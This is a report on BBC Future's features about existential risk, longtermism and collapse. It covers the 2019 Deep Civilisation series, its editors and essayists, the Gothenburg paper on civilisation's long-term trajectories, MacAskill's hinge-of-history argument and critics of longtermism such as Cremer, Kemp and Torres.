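# BBC Future's features on existential risk, longtermism and artificial intelligence

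## What BBC Future is, who pays for it and who has edited it

BBC Future is the science, technology and health features section of BBC.com, the BBC's commercial website for readers outside the United Kingdom. It opened in February 2012 with columns about memory, medical myths and the transport of the future. It later published essays on human extinction, the far future and artificial intelligence, notably in Deep Civilisation, a 2019 series on the long view of humanity. This report describes those features using what their writers and institutes have written about them, press releases, interviews and the underlying papers, not BBC Future's own pages.

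### Existential risk and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Permanence separates it from an ordinary disaster such as a bad flu winter, which can close schools and fill hospitals, but only temporarily. An article in The Conversation from late 2022 cites two possibilities that the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill has raised: an engineered pathogen that wipes out the human species, and an inescapable tyrannical regime enabled by AI. People might live through the tyranny but permanently lose nearly everything they could otherwise have become, which is why the definition covers more than extinction.

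Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. A coastal town, for example, might have enough money this year either to resurface its roads or to build a sea wall that will mostly protect people who are not yet born. Many residents who have never heard of longtermism would vote for the wall. A longtermist extends the same concern to people who may live thousands or millions of years from now.

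MacAskill coined the name "longtermism" in 2017, according to The Conversation, and it caught on within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Effective altruists began with impartiality across space, the idea that the wellbeing of a stranger on another continent counts as much as a neighbour's. Longtermism adds impartiality across time. Because the number of future people could be enormous, even small probabilities of helping them matter a great deal. A 1% chance of helping a trillion people in the future has an expected value of 10 billion people helped, ten times the value of certainly helping a billion people today, but to many people choosing that chance looks like gambling with lives.

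Two university institutes are also part of this history. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research institute at Oxford, opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, studies threats of extinction and civilisational collapse.

### The launch in February 2012

None of this was on the agenda when BBC Worldwide, then the BBC's commercial arm, announced the new section in New York on 22 February 2012 and in London a day later. In the American announcement, *Welcome to BBC Future* (2012), the company promised to go "beyond reporting" and into the personal and societal implications of advances in science, technology, health and the environment. The London version, carried by the Indonesian news agency Antara, listed 12 columns of two or three stories each, along with commissioned features,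 infographics, 60-second audio clips and video from *Click*, the BBC's technology programme. A column on how "we can intelligently design our planet to ensure its survival" came closest to addressing the fate of humanity. Otherwise the section was to look about a decade ahead. Jonathan Fildes, the launch editor, gave as an example the kind of car a reader would be driving in ten years.

The first writers included Ed Yong, Philip Ball and Sharon Weinberger, all established science or technology journalists, and Matt Novak, who wrote for the Smithsonian as its "Paleofuturist". Yong's column shows how the section treated predictions. Yong (2012) explained in *Will we ever…?* that science news stories tend to include a sentence, four or five paragraphs down, about some optimistic application that a discovery might one day lead to. The column would expand that sentence into a thousand words on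 the steps and obstacles between the discovery and the application. In the first instalments, Yong asked whether anyone would ever decode dreams (no) and grow new organs (yes), but was more interested in how one gets to the answer. Yong ruled out some questions, such as a cure for cancer, as too big for a column, and the survival of the species would probably have been too big as well.

Tom Stafford wrote a column about everyday questions in psychology and neuroscience. Mind Hacks' *Neurohacks column at BBC Future* (2012) announced his first two topics, why names are so hard to recall and whether everybody sees the same colours, and invited readers to suggest more.

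BBC Worldwide wanted the long features, by contrast, to investigate current debates, such as whether social media could predict the future and how to feed seven billion people. Simon Frantz, the deputy editor, gave a fuller explanation nearly a year after the launch, in Scientific American's *ScienceOnline2012 interview with Simon Frantz*. Readers had told the BBC that they wanted science and technology writing that went deeper into subjects outside the news, done in a "BBC way". Frantz compared the columns to blogs, because the writer's voice mattered as much as the subject. Frantz also saw room for pieces longer than an ordinary magazine feature but shorter than a popular science book, and pointed to one that BBC Future had just published, about three science writers who became biohackers. The drawback of working outside the news cycle was that people had to find the articles through recommendations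 on social networks. But it also meant that BBC Future could publish an essay on the next million years without waiting for a news event.

### Advertising, the licence fee and the readership

In Britain the BBC gets most of its money from the television licence fee. Every household that watches live television or any BBC content has to pay the fee, which was £180 a year in December 2026, according to ABC News' *The US opposes a proposal to change the way the BBC is funded* (2026). BBC.com is funded separately. In October 2007 the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body, allowed the BBC to sell advertising on a website for users abroad. Only people outside Britain would see the adverts, and the BBC would put the revenue back into its news and its international businesses, Daswani reported in *BBC Gets Go-Ahead to Commercialize BBC Website Outside U.K.* BBC.com opened that November.

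BBC Future began as a product for overseas readers. Nick Ascheim, who ran digital media for BBC Worldwide's American arm, described the launch as part of a continuing effort to provide "content that our audiences crave and our advertisers want to be associated with". Lexus sponsored the section in the United States.

Readers on British connections could not see the site. They got a notice, which Yong copied out in full, saying that the licence fee did not fund the service, that BBC Worldwide ran it commercially and that the profits went back to BBC programme-makers. Yong, who was writing from Britain, could not open the column's page and instead republished each instalment on a personal blog three days later. Mind Hacks warned its British readers about the notice and told them there were workarounds.

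The potential audience was large all the same. In the announcement that Antara carried, BBC Worldwide said BBC.com had averaged around 58 million unique users a month from April to September 2011, 17% more than a year earlier. That figure covers all of BBC.com, including news and sport, and predates BBC Future.

BBC Studios, now the BBC's commercial arm, began charging some American readers in June 2025. Software tracks how much visitors read and how long they stay, and heavy users can pay $49.99 a year for unlimited news articles and feature stories (AIB, *BBC announces subscription service for USA*, 2025). Light users still read for free, and the site kept its adverts. BBC.com had 139 million visitors worldwide by then, nearly 60 million of them in the United States. BBC Studios said that British audiences could get everything on the site through the BBC's other services. By September 2026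 there was also a Canadian subscription, at CAN$69.99 (BBC Studios, *BBC.com Adds Early Access Podcasts for Pay Model Subscribers*, 2026).

BBC Future is therefore separate from BBC News, which ran its own pieces on human extinction. Both publish under the BBC's name on the same website, so it is easy to credit one with the other's work. Under the 2007 arrangement, according to Daswani, BBC Worldwide took charge of developing BBC.com with help from the BBC's global news division, while BBC News kept editorial control of the news pages. BBC Worldwide later created BBC Future as a features section to complement the site's existing science and technology news.

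### The editors

Fildes had been technology editor at BBC News and a science radio producer before launching BBC Future, according to *Jonathan Fildes*, a biography from the advertising conference ad:tech Tokyo. Fildes later became editorial director of BBC.com's features sites outside North America, including BBC Future, BBC Travel, BBC Culture and BBC Earth. Frantz, the deputy, had spent about seven years in the laboratory studying the genetics of heart disease, then run the news section of *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* and later worked as an editor on the Nobel Prize website.

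Sources name two people as editor of BBC Future in 2019. Knight Science Journalism's *Meet Richard Fisher* (2020), a profile from the fellowship programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes Fisher as having edited BBC Future for the five years to February 2020, so from about 2015. But the European Meteorological Society's *Amanda Ruggeri*, the page for a journalism award she won in 2019 for a 2017 BBC Future article on Miami and rising seas, gives her title as "Editor, London Features and Editor, BBC Future". BOLD's *Amanda Ruggeri* also includes the editorship in her eight years on the BBC's international features team.

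Both can be right. Fisher led BBC Future and also oversaw the BBC.com features sites as a group, according to European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist*. Most likely, he moved up to the wider job, Ruggeri took over BBC Future under him, and the MIT profile combined his two posts. It is therefore unclear who held the title of editor in 2019, while the Deep Civilisation series was running. The science writer David Robson was also an editor at BBC Future, and at *New Scientist* before or after, according to Penguin Random House's *David Robson*.

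### Richard Fisher

Of these editors, Fisher has the closest connection with the long-term future as a subject. He studied geology at Durham University but had more fun reviewing DJ nights for a student website, and he left the field in 2002. He took a postgraduate course in magazine journalism at City University in London, then worked at *New Scientist* as a news editor and a features editor before moving to the BBC. According to Knight Science Journalism, geology gave him a habit of seeing the world over long stretches of time.

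Fisher spent the academic year 2019–20 at MIT as a Knight Science Journalism Fellow. He studied short-termism, the habit of favouring immediate concerns at the expense of the future, and wanted to know how it became so pervasive and whether it is part of human nature or something recent. One of his examples was a politician up for re-election who represents coal-mining voters and knows that the world is moving towards renewable energy, but would be rewarded for acting on that knowledge only after the electoral term. Fisher listed climate change, antibiotic resistance, inequality and poverty as problems that a longer view would help with, but not extinction or AI. His interest in the long term went beyond existential risk. He came to it through geology and the failings of politics, whereas MacAskill came to it through moral philosophy.

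Fisher both edited and wrote for the BBC. As an editor he looked for new writers and fixed their drafts. He told the MIT profile's author that some writers leave gaps he has to fill, and some include too much detail, which he has to cut. He also wrote under his own name, and his website, *Richard Fisher*, lists the Deep Civilisation season and BBC articles on the perils of short-termism, "generational amnesia" and 30 terms for understanding artificial intelligence. By September 2023 he was a senior journalist with BBC Studios who wrote and commissioned for BBC Future, according to FUTURES Podcast's *The Long View w/ Richard Fisher* (2023). The episode shares its title with his book on long-term thinking, published that March.

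An article by Fisher is evidence of his own views. When an editor at BBC Future commissioned an essay from a philosopher or a risk researcher, the editor thought the argument was worth readers' time but did not necessarily agree with it. BBC Future had several editors, so someone other than Fisher may have commissioned an essay that appeared while he worked there.

Fisher has since left the BBC for *Aeon*, an online magazine of long essays, where he is a senior editor. He also teaches science communication at University College London as an honorary professor. According to Aeon's *Richard Fisher*, he commissions essays on the physical sciences and technology, mostly from academics, expert professionals and book authors. He edited Luke Kemp's "The rewards of ruin", which argues that when past societies collapsed, most of their people often ended up better off.

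## The Deep Civilisation series of 2019

BBC Future opened its Deep Civilisation series on 10 January 2019 with Richard Fisher's essay "The perils of short-termism: Civilisation's greatest threat". In the launch statement, which the Long Now Foundation reprinted, it promised to "stand back from the daily news cycle" and to publish writers, researchers and artists who look beyond the short term.

Fisher began with his young daughter, who might live to see 2100. Journalists often use that year as a milestone, but according to the Long Now Foundation, thinking about it as part of a child's life made Fisher realise how rarely people take the long view. The rest of the essay surveyed attempts to encourage longer-term thinking, including the foundation's 10,000 Year Clock and the Future Library, to which writers such as Margaret Atwood submit books that nobody will read until 2114.

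The daughter makes the subject easier to approach, because in 2019 the year 2100 was 81 years off and most parents already care what will happen to their children in old age. Caring about strangers in the far future is much harder. For the longer view, Fisher drew on an academic paper, "Long-term trajectories of human civilization". Häggström (2019), who co-wrote the paper, called Fisher's essay "long but highly comprehensible" in *Recognized by the BBC for our work on the long-term future*, and said it dealt with a central human predicament, how to weigh short-term concerns against long-term ones.

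### Who wrote the essays

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, credits Fisher with commissioning the series, whoever was editor at the time. Sandberg lists 14 essays from that spring, the last of them his own. Researchers at existential-risk institutes wrote five of them: Luke Kemp, Lauren Holt and Simon Beard of CSER, Sandberg himself, and Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank.

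A more mixed group wrote the other nine. Fisher and David Robson wrote one each, and the author Tom Chatfield wrote two, one on technology and one on prediction. The journalist Brandon Ambrosino covered the evolution of religion, and Mico Tatalovic, also a journalist, covered the future of life on Earth. The philosopher Roman Krznaric argued for reinventing democracy for the long term, Ella Saltmarshe and Beatrice Pembroke wrote together about art and culture, and Alexander Rose explained how to build something that lasts 10,000 years.

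Most of the series was written by people who were not existential-risk researchers, and much of it was about other subjects. Apart from Fisher's opening piece, the only essays with collapse, catastrophe or threats to humanity in their titles were by Kemp, Baum and Sandberg, each from one of the institutes. No title mentions artificial intelligence.

The essayists didn't have to consult sceptics, as a reporter covering a young and contested field normally would, and they had an interest in readers taking the subject seriously. CSER told its management board in its *Six Month Report* (2019) that BBC articles by Kemp, Holt and Beard had drawn over 1.5 million views, a total that includes a second article, on the biggest threats to humanity. In its next report, CSER listed Beard's BBC Future essay, on whether people could ever share universal moral principles, under "Public Engagement – Field-building".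 CSER used "field-building" to mean fostering a worldwide community of people working on existential risk, so for Beard's employer the essay was also a way to enlarge the field.

That is a reason to read the essays as advocacy as well as explanation, though it does not make them wrong. Fisher would also have struggled to find qualified outsiders. Häggström and Rhodes (2019) wrote in *Guest editorial* that the study of existential risk was not yet an established academic discipline, and many of the people in it knew one another. Baum and Sandberg co-wrote the paper that Fisher used in his opening essay, along with other contributors. Baum's own essay, published on 9 April, also drew on that paper, according to GCRI.

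Two of the CSER authors, Kemp and Holt, were recent recruits whom the centre had announced only in the autumn of 2018. Kemp had a background in international relations and climate policy and had been working as an economics consultant, while Holt had studied zoology and applied ecology. Beard, a philosopher who now publishes as S. J. Beard, had already appeared on *Newsnight* and BBC Radio.

BBC Future also took the series to the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, with a free event in the BBC Tent. Hay Festival's *Long-termism* lists the panel as Krznaric, the astronomer and CSER co-founder Martin Rees, and Sophie Howe, then the future generations commissioner for Wales, with the BBC presenter Linda Geddes as chair. CSER's *BBC Future at Hay Festival* (2019) mentions three problems (climate change, poverty and the overuse of antibiotics) that are closer to Fisher's interests than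 to those of most existential-risk researchers.

### The Gothenburg paper

The trajectories paper came out of a research programme on existential risk that Sandberg and Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, organised in Gothenburg in September and October 2017. The participants held daily seminars that tended "to go on for hours", Häggström (2019) writes in *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published*. A Swedish radio journalist was surprised at how happy everyone seemed. The programme opened with two days of public talks, and on the next day, 9 September, Baum led the discussion that became the paper.

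Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, asked what human civilisation will look like in a million, a billion or a trillion years. They counted as human any civilisation that traces back to today's population, even if another species or machines end up running it, because *Homo sapiens* is unlikely to stay the same species for that long. They sorted the possible futures into four kinds:

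- Status quo trajectories, in which civilisation continues in a form that people today would broadly recognise.
- Catastrophe trajectories, in which one or more events do civilisation serious harm, up to and including extinction.
- Technological transformation trajectories, in which a breakthrough in AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology, for example, puts civilisation on a fundamentally different course.
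- Astronomical trajectories, in which civilisation spreads beyond Earth.

Some futures fit more than one description. If an AI got out of control and killed most people, that would be both a transformation and a catastrophe.

Baum and colleagues had several reasons to doubt that the status quo will last. The strongest is that the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. Major extinctions have also been frequent enough that a civilisation like ours would be lucky to survive even a billion years. To last longer, people would probably need radical new technology or homes in space, either of which would end the status quo. Technology and society are also changing quickly, and farming and industry have transformed civilisation before, so another transformation could come fairly soon. Baum and colleagues concluded that civilisation is likely to "either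 end catastrophically or expand dramatically".

The longest part of the paper is about catastrophes that leave survivors. Baum and colleagues thought farming would probably persist or return, because survivors would have modern crops and livestock, and books on how to use them. If farming didn't return quickly, though, it could take a very long time. Warm periods between ice ages have come roughly every 100,000 years. Humans have had something like their present mental abilities through three of them, and developed farming in only one.

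Industry would be harder to recover. It has arisen only once, in Britain. China, Greece, India and Rome all had advanced farming societies with large trading networks, but none industrialised. The cheapest fossil fuels and metal ores are also gone, although survivors could use water power and mine ruined cities for steel. The article tentatively put the chance that industry would never return at about even. For this reason it suggested, against some earlier writers, that preventing extinction may not be categorically more important than preventing a disaster that kills most people.

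Even if civilisation recovered from a catastrophe, the delay could leave it smaller than it would have been. Suppose an expanding civilisation doubles in size every period, so its size after t periods is 2^t. If a catastrophe delays the expansion by n periods, the size is 2^(t−n). As long as the doubling continues, a delay of three periods leaves civilisation an eighth as large as it would have been. If growth stops at a fixed ceiling, such as every habitable planet in the galaxy, the delayed civilisation eventually catches up. Growth in space would probably slow down anyway, because a civilisation spreading outwards at a constant top speed fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of the elapsed time, which is slower than doubling every period.

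How much any of this should affect decisions today depends on ethics. Baum and colleagues worked through what follows if all welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, but added that some of the 14 authors reject that view. Sandberg was bolder in the press release, quoted by Häggström (2018), saying that people today live near "the dawn of history" and that this gives them surprising power over what follows.

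### Must civilisation end or expand?

The argument from the Sun is sound, but it doesn't apply to the next few thousand years. Over shorter periods, the main threat to the status quo is that small yearly risks add up. One calculation in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts to estimate the chance that the world gets through a given year without either a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity or a jump to explosive economic growth. The estimate is 99.85% based on forecasts from superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, and 99.3% based on those from experts in the relevant fields.

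If those odds never changed, the status quo would have an 86% chance of lasting a century and a 22% chance of lasting a thousand years, based on the superforecasters' figure. Based on the experts' figure, the chances would be 50% and less than 0.1%. These forecasts are several years old, and civilisation could well recover from losing a tenth of its people. Still, even a small yearly risk, if it stayed constant, would make surviving a million years very unlikely.

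However, if the yearly risk started at the superforecasters' level and halved every century, the status quo would have about a 74% chance of surviving indefinitely, at least until the Sun ended it. Baum and colleagues accept that civilisation may be very resilient, and that radical technology and space travel may prove elusive. But they reply that people living in a civilisation are at least as likely to overestimate its durability as to underestimate it. This warning about bias is fair, but it includes no estimate of the risk.

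Baum and colleagues also have few precedents for predicting another transformation. They cite farming and industry, but when they discuss recovery after a catastrophe, they warn that industry arose only once and that a single case is a poor basis for prediction. The same caution applies to predicting a new transformation.

A bigger difficulty is the step from "the status quo won't last" to "civilisation will end or expand". Over a million years, ordinary change would produce a society that nobody today would recognise. If that counts as leaving the status quo, the status quo is almost bound to end, but its replacement could be peaceful, stable and confined to Earth. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) describes one such possibility, "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation deliberately limits its expansion to reach a long-term balance. It also simulates cycles of collapse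 and recovery over 1,000 years in ten scenarios. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) argues that temporarily becoming less technological has been a common and healthy response to catastrophe in human history. Baum and colleagues mention plateaus and cycles, but their headline conclusion leaves these out.

The paper therefore best supports the claim that present-day civilisation is very unlikely to be around in a million years. It gives much weaker grounds for thinking that civilisation must either collapse or spread through space, and almost none for saying when either would happen.

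### Kemp on collapse

Kemp's essay for the series, "Are we on the road to civilisation collapse?", appeared on 19 February 2019 and started from history. According to CSER's notice, we can learn how much risk we face today from the demise of past civilisations, and "the signs are worsening". A graphic by Kemp showed how long ancient civilisations had lasted. The average was 336 years, according to *The Lifespans of Ancient Civilizations*, and a few, such as the Olmecs and the Kushites, lasted about a thousand years or more.

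Industrial civilisation is around 250 years old, which would suggest it is nearly due to collapse only if societies become more fragile with age. Kemp built on a study by Samuel Arbesman of 42 empires, in which an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. If that is right, a society's age does not help predict when it will end. With an average lifespan of 336 years and a constant risk, any society would have about a 26% chance of ending in the next century.

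Later research, however, suggested that states do age. According to the University of Exeter, the ecologist Marten Scheffer saw the BBC graphic and had the idea of analysing states as researchers analyse human mortality. His team, which according to *why civilizations collapse* (2024) included Kemp, studied 324 pre-modern states. The risk of a state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. In humans, by contrast, the risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years.

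Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, called the BBC Future data "still incomplete" and described a replacement covering more than 440 states over about 5,000 years. He counted states instead of civilisations because there are few accepted definitions of a civilisation and it is even harder to say when one began or ended. He left out 30 societies whose statehood or dates were too uncertain, including the Maya and the Indus Valley civilisation. Even in the new data, what counts as an ending varies, from the collapse of a whole society to Rome's change from republic to empire or a coup that brought in a new Chinese dynasty. An average lifespan taken from records like these measures how long political arrangements last, which may be much shorter than the time before a society falls apart. For example, the British Academy's *What makes and breaks civilisations?* notes that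 some Maya centres appear to have declined while others survived for long periods.

The main objection is that ancient states may be poor guides to a global industrial society, and better data would not remove it. *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, which reuses Kemp's 2019 figures, treats civilisations as a single group provided they lived under relatively similar circumstances, such as in how they obtained energy. A world economy that runs largely on fossil fuels doesn't meet that condition. *The Case for Technosignatures* goes further and argues that nobody can use Earth's past to predict how long a technological society will last.

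Kemp agrees that the modern world is different, but thinks the difference makes collapse more dangerous. In an *Aeon* essay that CSER excerpted as *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019), Kemp wrote that past collapses were often slow and mild, and sometimes benefited the people who lived through them. The outcome depends partly on how easily and safely people can return to other forms of society. Kemp feared that people today could not, and that collapse in the modern world "might have only a dark future".

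This reply concerns how bad a collapse would be, but the objection was mainly about how likely one is. Kemp's best argument on likelihood is that states still exist. He defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources by coercion and impose rules on a territory's population, and argues that this definition covers both the Egypt of the pharaohs and the modern United States. Scheffer adds that some of the forces that destabilised old states, such as scarcity and perceived unfairness, are still at work.

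If so, history can show which weaknesses to look for. It is much less useful for quantifying the danger, because none of the 324 states in Scheffer's study had nuclear weapons, modern medicine, or a rival that had either. Kemp, who later became a critic of existential-risk research, developed the historical argument in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025).

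## The case for longtermism and its critics, 2020 to 2023

Most of the Deep Civilisation essays encouraged readers to think further ahead, which does not require a moral theory. Between 2020 and 2022, BBC Future published three features that came closer to longtermism as a doctrine. Richard Fisher asked in September 2020 whether we live at the "hinge of history", the journalist Di Minardi wrote about permanent totalitarianism in October 2020, and William MacAskill explained longtermism himself in August 2022.

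### The hinge of history

The hinge of history is a time at which people have unusually great influence over the long-term future, and the hypothesis says that we live in it. The phrase comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely in the next few centuries. BBC Future put "long-termism" and "existential risk" in the web address of Fisher's feature, which Swannell (2020) recorded in *Are we living at the 'hinge of history'?*

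Parfit asserted the claim but hardly argued for it. MacAskill (2020) examined it in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, a paper that has the same title as Fisher's feature and is also dated September 2020. He described two views that might support the claim. On the "time of perils" view, technology has made extinction unusually likely, but the danger will pass once people become wiser or settle other planets. On the "value lock-in" view, a coming technology, most prominently superintelligence, will allow those who control it to impose their values on the rest of history.

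MacAskill measured influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or time directly rather than investing it. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a longtermist who gives today needs a reason, such as living at the hinge of history, to think that today's opportunities are far better than later ones.

MacAskill's first argument against the hinge hypothesis is about base rates. Suppose that 100 trillion people are still to come, a low figure for a civilisation that spreads to other stars. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that you are among the million most influential people is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, you would need evidence about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call a ratio of 100 "decisive", and a clinical trial that just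 reaches the usual threshold for significance gives a ratio of around 3. The arguments for the hypothesis are informal and mostly about events that haven't happened yet, so he doubted that they could give a ratio anywhere near 10 million.

The gap is smaller than it looks because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so four pieces with a ratio of 100 each would bring the chance to about even. But the arguments that we live at the hinge of history are hardly independent, since many depend on the same guesses about future technology.

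MacAskill thought the claim was suspicious as well as unlikely. If someone deals a whole pack of cards in perfect order, the best explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, if people conclude that they live at the most important moment ever, they have probably made a mistake. They can see the events around them much more clearly than those of other centuries, and people who want more action to prevent extinction have a motive to exaggerate. His example was Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

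The second counterargument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and knew nothing about asteroid impacts. We would rather such a person had left their money to us than spent it trying to improve the long-run future. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out the idea of nuclear winter. Knowledge and moral understanding have improved since, and MacAskill expected both to keep improving, so later people should be able to do more good with the same resources.

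There are also two arguments in favour. People still live on a single planet, where one disaster could reach everyone, any given sum is a large share of the world's resources, and a message can cross civilisation almost instantly. In a civilisation spread across the stars, a message to even the nearest neighbour would take years. MacAskill thought this should shift our beliefs a good deal, but the single-planet period could last tens of thousands of years. A second planet would also offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

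The other argument, which MacAskill considered the strongest, is that growth is unusually fast and cannot stay that way. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth also means people are inventing things quickly, which makes it more likely that they will soon invent whatever determines the future. But this argument applies to a period of centuries or millennia, not specifically to the present generation. MacAskill concluded that history's most influential people could well be born in the next few millennia but probably aren't alive now, and that altruists should generally invest. He published the final version in 2022, in an Oxford University Press book about Parfit's legacy.

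His colleague Andreas Mogensen thought the first argument did not address Parfit's worry that humanity might not survive, because MacAskill's version of the hypothesis assumes that it survives and fills the galaxy. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) supposed a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is one in 7,700. Multiplying that by the 10% chance gives one in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than the figure MacAskill gets by assuming a trillion trillion future people. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8,600 would then be enough to raise the probability to one in ten.

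Mogensen's correction is mathematically right, and it makes the idea that we live at the hinge of history much less absurd as a starting point, but it doesn't show that we do. The 10% is an assumption, and in the futures where it comes true, people today rank high mainly because nobody comes after them. The inductive argument is weak because later people, though they may know more, will be unable to use what they know if a catastrophe or a lock-in happens first.

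### A fate "worse than extinction"

*The grim fate that could be 'worse than extinction'* (Minardi, 2020) was about one such lock-in. It opened by asking what past totalitarian governments would have become if nobody had defeated them. It took a world war to stop the Nazis, and they might have lasted much longer if they had built an atomic bomb before the United States. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reprinted these opening lines and credited them to BBC News, although its link said BBC Future.

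The feature examined the less familiar part of the definition of existential risk, in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its potential. In the Nazi example, Germany's enemies were outside its control and had their own armies. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so to last permanently it would only need to prevent rebellion, splits among its leaders and its own decay. No regime has managed that, and it is unclear whether better surveillance and weapons could make it possible. Settling other planets might not help much, since MacAskill listed perennial totalitarianism among the risks that would remain.

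Whether such a regime would be worse than extinction depends on how people lived under it. If their lives were so bad that never existing would have been better, every new generation would add to the harm. If life were merely drab and unfree, many people would still prefer it to extinction. In the lines the think tank reprinted, Minardi makes the milder claim that this fate "could be just as bad".

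### MacAskill explains longtermism

MacAskill's "What is longtermism and why does it matter?" appeared on BBC Future in early August 2022. His book *What We Owe the Future* came out the same month, according to Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022). Luke Freeman, an effective altruist, recommended the essay on the movement's online forum on 8 August. Freeman (2022), in *[BBC Future] What is longtermism and why does it matter?*, called it a great feature piece and mentioned that it also promoted MacAskill's new book. He supplied links for sharing it and screenshots for Instagram, because good coverage would help ensure "that these ideas are represented well".

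The essay was a small part of a large launch. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter on 2 August, *The New Yorker* published a profile of MacAskill on the same day as Freeman's post, and *Time* followed two days later. Asterisk's *What We Owe The Future* describes adverts for the book as being everywhere, whereas MacAskill's previous book had a modest launch. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the BBC among the outlets that featured MacAskill or the book, and attributes the publicity to a well-funded and well-organised movement.

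There is a good case for letting an advocate like MacAskill explain longtermism himself, since he knows the arguments as well as anyone and a reporter condensing them could easily get them wrong. But readers deciding whether longtermism is true also need to know which steps in the argument other philosophers reject, and an author with a book to sell is badly placed to judge how serious those objections are.

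The weaker version of longtermism makes the long-run future *a* key moral priority, and the stronger version makes it *the* key priority. Accepting the weaker version doesn't commit anyone to the stronger one, which is much more demanding. According to Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, MacAskill defends the weaker version in work for the public, such as *What We Owe the Future*, and the stronger one in academic papers.

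Much of the case for preventing extinction depends on whether it is good to create additional happy people. Many people think it is neutral, so a couple who decide against a third child have not made the world any worse. Longtermists generally disagree, as Crary explains, and so they count the trillions of people who would never be born as an enormous loss. Someone who thinks new lives are neutral could still oppose extinction for the sake of those it would kill, but not for the sake of the trillions who would never be born. The question matters less for Minardi's subject, permanent tyranny, because that would harm people who actually live under it.

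Quillette raised the practical objection that our predictions and plans become less certain the further ahead we look. This is a serious problem for any scheme to improve life a million years from now, but a much smaller one for preventing a pandemic this century, because almost any good future depends on people surviving.

### Whose values?

By the time MacAskill's essay appeared, longtermism had several prominent critics, who objected to the doctrine, its institutions and its funders rather than to BBC Future. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* mentions the BBC in a list of outlets that had published articles by or about MacAskill, but the list doesn't single out BBC Future.

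Two of the critics, Carla Zoe Cremer at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER, worked inside the field. Kemp had also written BBC Future's essay on collapse. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the study of existential risk had grown out of a "techno-utopian approach" made up of transhumanism (the hope of moving beyond present human biology), total utilitarianism (which aims for the largest possible sum of wellbeing) and strong longtermism.

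Few people hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, in which 90% of respondents were men. They thought it risky for such a small group's values to shape research that affects everybody.

Longtermists can reply that an unpopular view may still be correct, as Cremer and Kemp accept. Most educated Europeans in 1600, for example, would have voted for slavery. A poll of everyone alive today would also leave out future people, whose interests longtermists say they defend.

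The critics have a stronger point about definitions. Bostrom includes reaching "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature, in humanity's potential. Many people would call it a success if humanity lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for a billion years without major new technology, but his account would class that as an existential catastrophe, along with a nuclear war that killed everyone. Anyone who defines existential risk as the risk of losing humanity's potential therefore has to say what that potential is, and there is still little survey evidence on what the public wants from the far future. Cremer and Kemp proposed studying the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of which future would be best, and giving the public more say over policy. Longtermists would give up very little by accepting the first proposal, because they could still make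 their moral case alongside the research.

### Sacrificing people alive today

Émile Torres, a former visiting scholar at CSER, criticized longtermism more harshly in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, published in Current Affairs in July 2021. Torres distinguished longtermism from long-term thinking and agreed that society is dangerously short-sighted, but objected to longtermism's arithmetic. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves had considered a future of 10<sup>14</sup> lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then be worth a million lives on average. Torres imagined two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that reduces the risk by this tiny amount, and said that a longtermist would have to toss a coin to choose between them.

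Torres feared that people who think this way would treat climate change as a minor problem as long as humanity survives it, whatever happens to Bangladesh or the Maldives. One of the essay's examples is a 2013 thesis in which Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might matter more than saving one in a poor country, because workers in rich countries are more productive and innovative. Beckstead has since added a note, which Crary quotes, denying that lives in rich countries are "intrinsically more valuable" and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first.

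Longtermists can fairly complain about some of the quotations. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that our first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk, but omits the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to "standard utilitarians". Longtermists also usually advise on where the next donation should go, not on how governments should spend their entire budgets, and preventing pandemics and nuclear war protects people who are alive now. Even MacAskill wrote that there is no good theory of how to value tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and without one nobody should choose such a gamble with much confidence.

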